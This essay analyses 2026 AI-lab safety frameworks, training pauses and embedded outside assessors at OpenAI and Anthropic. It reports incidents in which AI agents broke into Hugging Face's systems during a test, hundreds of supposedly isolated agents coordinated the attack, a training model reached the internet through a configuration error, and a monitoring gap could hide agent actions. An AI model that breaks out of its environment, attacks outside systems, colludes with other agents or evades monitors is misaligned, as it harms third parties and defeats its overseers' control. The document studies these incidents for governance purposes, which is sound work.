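Research speed may be a better guide than opinions about whether a model could replace a colleague, but it is also hard to measure in time. A company sees faster progress only after it has happened, and then has to work out how much came from AI rather than extra staff or computing power. METR recommended tracking research spending and improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which might give an earlier warning.

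It also recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and let respondents give any percentage. An outside assessor could conduct the follow-up interviews with all respondents, so employees would not have to defend a worrying answer to the company that wants to launch the model.

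## Who can stop an AI release: the commitments and pauses of 2026

When Anthropic concluded from its staff survey that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it was also settling which of its own rules applied to it. OpenAI is in the same position with its models. The formula for audit quality stops at the report, but a report protects nobody if the launch goes ahead regardless, so the formula needs a third factor:

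chance that a fault stops a release = P(find) × P(report, given found) × P(stop, given reported)

If executives act on only half of the reports, even perfect testing and reporting will stop only half of the faults. In 2026, how often executives acted on reports depended mainly on what developers had promised and whether they kept those promises when doing so was expensive.

### Rules that bend when a rival ignores them

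OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

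The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it.

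A reasonable argument for the clause is that if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience its users and protect few people. But the clause also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the behaviour of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and a second developer with the same clause both start at 8. If a third company releases a model at 3, the other two could drop to 4 and still be more protective than it. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the condition is met, and the condition is easiest to satisfy once a dangerous model is already on the market.

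OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, the model at the centre of most of its 2026 decisions.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

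Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

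Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it changed the policy before its models reached the levels that would require those safeguards.

Its main argument was that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

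Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, still commits the company to delay in two situations. Both concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
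- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

That leaves out the race that worries people most, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it wrote in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

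The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything, and others expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. The critics have a good point about timing, because a promise to stop matters most when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, which is when a rival is close behind.

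In Anthropic's defence, GovAI notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The rewrite changed what it would do about future models. Anthropic also controlled the old pledge, because it judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and its board could amend the policy. But the old pledge gave employees and outsiders a simple rule to hold the company to, whereas under the new one they would first have to win an argument about what competitors are doing.

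### Who moves the thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The July version no longer includes the threshold that caused so much trouble with Opus 4.6, which was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that is probably due to automation.

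The July revision narrowed the second test. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. The explanation is sensible, but it means the developer is adjusting the standard while its models approach it.

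Loosening a rule does not always weaken a check. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, or sooner if it greatly increased the computing power behind its models, because it had found that the shorter interval made teams test frequently rather than thoroughly. A regulator might have allowed the same change, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the company's own board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

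### The decisions of August to November

OpenAI and Anthropic made all the decisions in this table themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI halts work on Astra that does not meet new security controls | Its tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold | A break-in by its agents in July, and the Astra results |
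| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run | It had put new security requirements in place |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses a pause in higher-risk training environments | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
| 1–3 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and begins to release it | It judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause covering its most capable models | A model in training gained limited internet access |
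| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did poorly in internal safety tests |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | It had fixed flaws found during the pause |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical | It limited access to vetted customers |

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

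Astra had no part in that attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

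This was less than the full halt the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, and that the new controls were the safeguards it needed to specify. But it had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI was therefore still working out the requirements for a Critical model when it might already have had one.

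### Two weeks, then the largest run

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, or training on scored attempts, for the latest models it meant to release. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

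OpenAI's new monitoring rules gave some staff the power to stop work. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the work, whereas NASA's managers had expected engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger. The rule applies to suspicious events during training or testing, though, and does not give those teams a veto over a launch.

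On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run it had been holding back. Four days later, it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing the model to customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one getting past Astra's refusals would be about 59% (1 − 0.915^10). For that reason, OpenAI had other defences, including automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

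OpenAI had also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a relevant test, but one modelled on the last incident may not reveal how the next will happen. An independent reviewer might well have reached the same decision, but the release rested on OpenAI's judgment of its own tests and safeguards, after it had held the model back for weeks.

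### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and during the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents found previously unknown flaws and faulty settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had not found an easy way for the agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

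OpenAI ended its pause and resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

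Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Of OpenAI's decisions to pause, this one probably hurt the company most. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for respecting such limits. The account comes from the Wall Street Journal, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own announcements of the other pauses.

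*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's pause, in which the company halted cybersecurity tests by outside organisations and suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks. None of its commitments about competitors required this. Anthropic therefore paused even though it had dropped its pledge to do so, while OpenAI, which had a written rule to halt, slowed down and changed its controls. Judging from this small sample, a written promise is a poor guide to what a developer will do after an alarming incident.

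### What a voluntary pause says about independence

The pauses are evidence that a warning can outweigh a schedule. OpenAI delayed its most advanced model, accepted lasting disadvantages and, if the newspaper report is right, gave up a planned launch. NASA's managers delayed nothing over the foam strike on Columbia. The first Astra halt is particularly good evidence because it followed from OpenAI's own tests of a model that had not harmed anyone. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

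The two-week pause is weaker evidence that internal checks work. It came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI dealt with itself, but by then the company was already under close public scrutiny. Anthropic's pause also came after its models had broken into other organisations.

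None of the announcements describes a case where safety staff wanted to stop and prevailed over executives who wanted to continue. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so a pause may just show that the company's leaders agreed with the pause. A pause that they opposed would be a better test of independence.

Outsiders also see the pauses but not the warnings that didn't stop any work. Suppose OpenAI's staff raised five serious concerns in 2026 and each one stopped some work. P(stop, given reported) would be 100%. If they raised 50 and only five stopped any work, it would be 10%, but the public announcements would be the same. To estimate this probability, an assessor would need the record of internal warnings as well as the list of pauses.

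In November, California sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit may reveal some of that record. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, the kind of evidence that made the House investigation of Boeing so informative.

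### How much a delay could cost

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep going, though most of the figures are uncertain. On 29 September, Reuters repeated a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Talks were continuing, and investors might have agreed to less. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) also refers to a planned sale of shares to the public.

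The same day, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at its current rate, at close to $70 billion. In mid-August, The Business Times had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion. A rise of about 75% in seven weeks is possible after a major launch, but the two reports may have counted different things.

OpenAI's rivals were releasing models throughout this period. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra's release began, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. The timing is consistent with competition having shortened the pauses, but it is weak evidence, because leading developers now release models so often that almost any date would be close to a rival's launch.

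A training pause also delays the next product, but it costs less at first than one might expect from these revenue figures, since customers can keep paying for existing models. Shelving a finished model is more expensive because the company has already paid to develop it. OpenAI reportedly shelved one while it was looking for investors, which suggests that commercial pressure did not always determine whether a model was released.

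However, commercial interest may sometimes have favoured stopping. Another attack by OpenAI's agents could have brought lawsuits, new laws and nervous investors just before a sale of shares. Reynolds and Francis gave a similar explanation for why big accounting firms are strict. But such fears give a developer much less reason to stop over a fault that might never be discovered.

### Safety cases before training

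On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI proposed a more formal check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

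Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's proposal applied safety cases to training, which matters because the incidents of July and September happened before any release.

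A safety case for a training run might claim, for example, that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the company. Narrower claims would support this: that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Each of these needs its own evidence. The September escape would have refuted the first, and the weakness METR and Redwood found would have cast doubt on the second. A reviewer can challenge specific claims like these much more easily than a general assurance that training is safe.

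Making a safety case a condition for continuing also changes the burden of proof, because missing evidence then stops the run. A manager who wants to resume has a reason to give testers the time they need, but may also press the people writing the safety case to finish it. If the decision to continue is a formality, the safety case becomes one more step that someone can sign off prematurely.

The value of a safety case therefore depends on who writes it, who reviews it and who can reject it. The people running the training have to write much of it, since they know the system best. If OpenAI handled safety cases like its other safety reports, the Safety Advisory Group would review them and the company's leaders would decide whether to accept them, so nobody outside the company could reject one.

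Anthropic's risk reports already work in much this way. The company's experts draft them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot block a model, and the policy requires outside review only in limited cases or when the Trust asks for it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further, saying it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate.

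An outside reviewer with that power would have to judge a model that keeps changing during training, so evidence from the first week of a run may no longer hold in the fourth. Requiring a new review for every change would nearly halt training, but a single review at the start would miss abilities that appeared later. One compromise would be to specify in advance which test results and incidents require a new review, so that the developer could not later dismiss a bad result as unimportant. The reviewer would still need enough time to examine the evidence, and some evidence, such as Anthropic's laboratory trial, takes longer to gather than the interval between new models.

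By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its own process. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that the company wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases. OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control works on the computers that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. However, someone at OpenAI has to give the order. An outside reviewer who rejected a safety case would need the authority to require that order and a way to confirm that the run had stopped.

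## Outside assessors inside AI developers: access, time, money and the right to publish

An outside reviewer cannot judge a safety case without the records behind it, which the developer holds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI opened some of its records to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research so they could examine how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Their results appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

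On 29 July the reviewers agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. At OpenAI's request, one question was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the review period, which ended on 13 July, so the reviewers did not cover a later episode in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems.

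The plan allowed the reviewers two days on site. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI gave them a much larger set, for a total of about 1,300. If the review had ended on schedule, it would have relied on just over a fifth of these transcripts, all selected by OpenAI.

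### Eight minutes for each transcript

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To check for gaps in their records, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they held had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing small parts.

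The reviewers could not read all the transcripts themselves. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, or about eight minutes per transcript, and most of the transcripts would take a person days to read. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the models involved in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of messages and agents are probably the most reliable part of the report, because the reviewers had tested those records for gaps. The accounts of why particular agents acted as they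 did depend more on summaries that nobody had time to verify.

More time would have reduced the problem. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged before the report came out that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months. The reviewers had six days, and without AI help they could have covered only a small part of the material, so using it was reasonable.

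OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The public report describes the important redactions wherever the two sides could agree on wording, and METR said it knew of no other redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

Another team had less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. It also reported that the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. For the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about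 risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What the companies promised and what METR wanted

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to internal material. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access" to the company's systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

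Publication was harder to agree on than access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

In October METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it also wanted assessors to have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, as quoted by Mother Jones.

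These requests concern both what assessors can find out and how they report it. An employee who speaks with a manager in the room has reason to be careful, so the assessor learns less. A report that comes out months late may describe a model the company has already replaced. Readers who don't know what the assessor was not allowed to see may mistake a narrow check for a thorough one.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

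On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

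Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms meet much of what METR had asked for.

They apply only to METR, though. Anthropic has three tiers of assessors, and METR was the only one in the top tier. Assessors in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Assessors in the lowest tier need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review. It was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and holding early talks with Hugging Face.

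Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator that the banks cannot dismiss, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell was commenting from outside, but the Hugging Face review supports his concern, since three people could not read the records of a single incident.

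### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said the work behind them began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR had spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews, far longer than most outside testers get before a launch.

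METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. This finding was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

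According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check little of METR's reasoning. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the full evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a serious argument because the report is about what speeds up AI research. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as McCandlish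 acknowledged, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

The reviewers had weaker publication rights in a review from two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text but redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had seen far less information that a competitor would want. The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence because assessors with better access will usually have more to leave out.

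Investors also rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing the working papers. But PCAOB inspectors can review those papers, and a court can order the accountant to produce them. If a second assessor with the same access examined METR's unredacted evidence, the public would have more reason to accept conclusions it cannot check itself.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR had already tested its models. Transluce studies how AI systems are evaluated and overseen, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

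The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on OpenAI's and the assessors' terms, as quoted by thezvi and described in the press. "Not stated" means these sources do not give the term.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
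| Length | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Not stated |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and results, and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Interviews | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Not stated |
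| Who may redact | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality |
| What may be published | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | Findings after redaction | Findings, except results on internal-only models | Findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Who pays | Not stated | METR takes no fee for its assessments | Not stated | Not stated |

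METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed for assessing alignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

Apollo's agreement gives the most detail on what happens when OpenAI and an assessor disagree. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can explain publicly how any limits affected its conclusions, but it may struggle to tell whether OpenAI withheld a file for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable.

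Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the assessment. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives the company under review some control over which evidence Apollo can publish.

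### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor could read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send each other.

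Internal emails were important in the Boeing and Columbia investigations because they recorded doubts that never reached the people who needed to hear them. An assessor who saw only approved documents and met only approved staff could easily miss such messages.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but objected that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral observer, but the narrow scope is also clear from OpenAI's own footnote.

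OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm what they had learned informally. The point about standards is fair, since the companies and assessors had been working out terms for only a few months. But Anthropic had already published broader terms for METR in October, and the lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised.

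One advantage of OpenAI's programme over Anthropic's is that it brings in four groups with different skills, while Anthropic had given its highest level of access to only one group. Several narrow assessments may find more than a single broad one if they cover different risks, but they may also leave gaps that no assessor has permission to examine.

Nightingale researchers said OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo would be free to say so, as it did when it declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, but OpenAI could still proceed without a definitive finding.

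### Three dismissals

On 1 October, after Altman's promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", but did not say what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that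 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed in an open letter, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Its full statement appears in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

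The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the investigation. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher from the Hugging Face review, partly in disappearing messages. The investigation reportedly began after a September press article about Astra's design. The three denied breaking any rules and said they were not the source for the September article.

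OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to act on real leaks, even those to a well-meaning researcher. But the three researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors in.

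That fear could weaken an assessment under either account. Employees who do not know what they may tell an assessor are safest saying little, so the assessor will find less. Written rules on what staff can share, agreed with the assessor before work begins, would protect both confidential information and the people who answer questions.

### What an assessor has to lose

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so it avoids the audit fee, the most obvious source of dependence in accounting. But developers still give METR free use of their models. During the Hugging Face review, that access was worth about $67,000 a day, which a charity would find hard to replace. Public or pooled funding could cover such costs, much as a central pool paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

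Developers also decide whether to invite an assessor back. The reviewers acknowledged in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The admission is unusually direct evidence that assessors can depend on a developer even when it pays them no fee. METR's reviewers were trying to keep developers open to future investigations by anyone. That motive is more public-spirited than that of an accountant who may go easy on a client to protect their income, but it could still soften a report. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, because readers could not otherwise have known.

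METR lacks the protection that DeAngelo saw in having many clients, because there are few leading developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one of them shut METR out, METR would lose a large part of the field it studies. Developers also depend on METR to some extent, because one that dropped it would have few well-known replacements and would have to explain its decision.

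The same scarcity makes random assignment less useful than it was in Gujarat. METR, Redwood and Apollo appear repeatedly in these assessments, so a draw would often choose a group that already works with the developer. This overlap also means that several developers may depend on the same method, so a mistake in it could affect all their assessments.

Careers and shares can also tie assessors to developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing organisation AVERI, formerly led policy research and preparation for advanced AI at OpenAI. Experience at a developer helps assessors know where to look. But former employees may still own shares in the developer, and other assessors may hope to work there. Readers can weigh these ties only if assessors disclose them.

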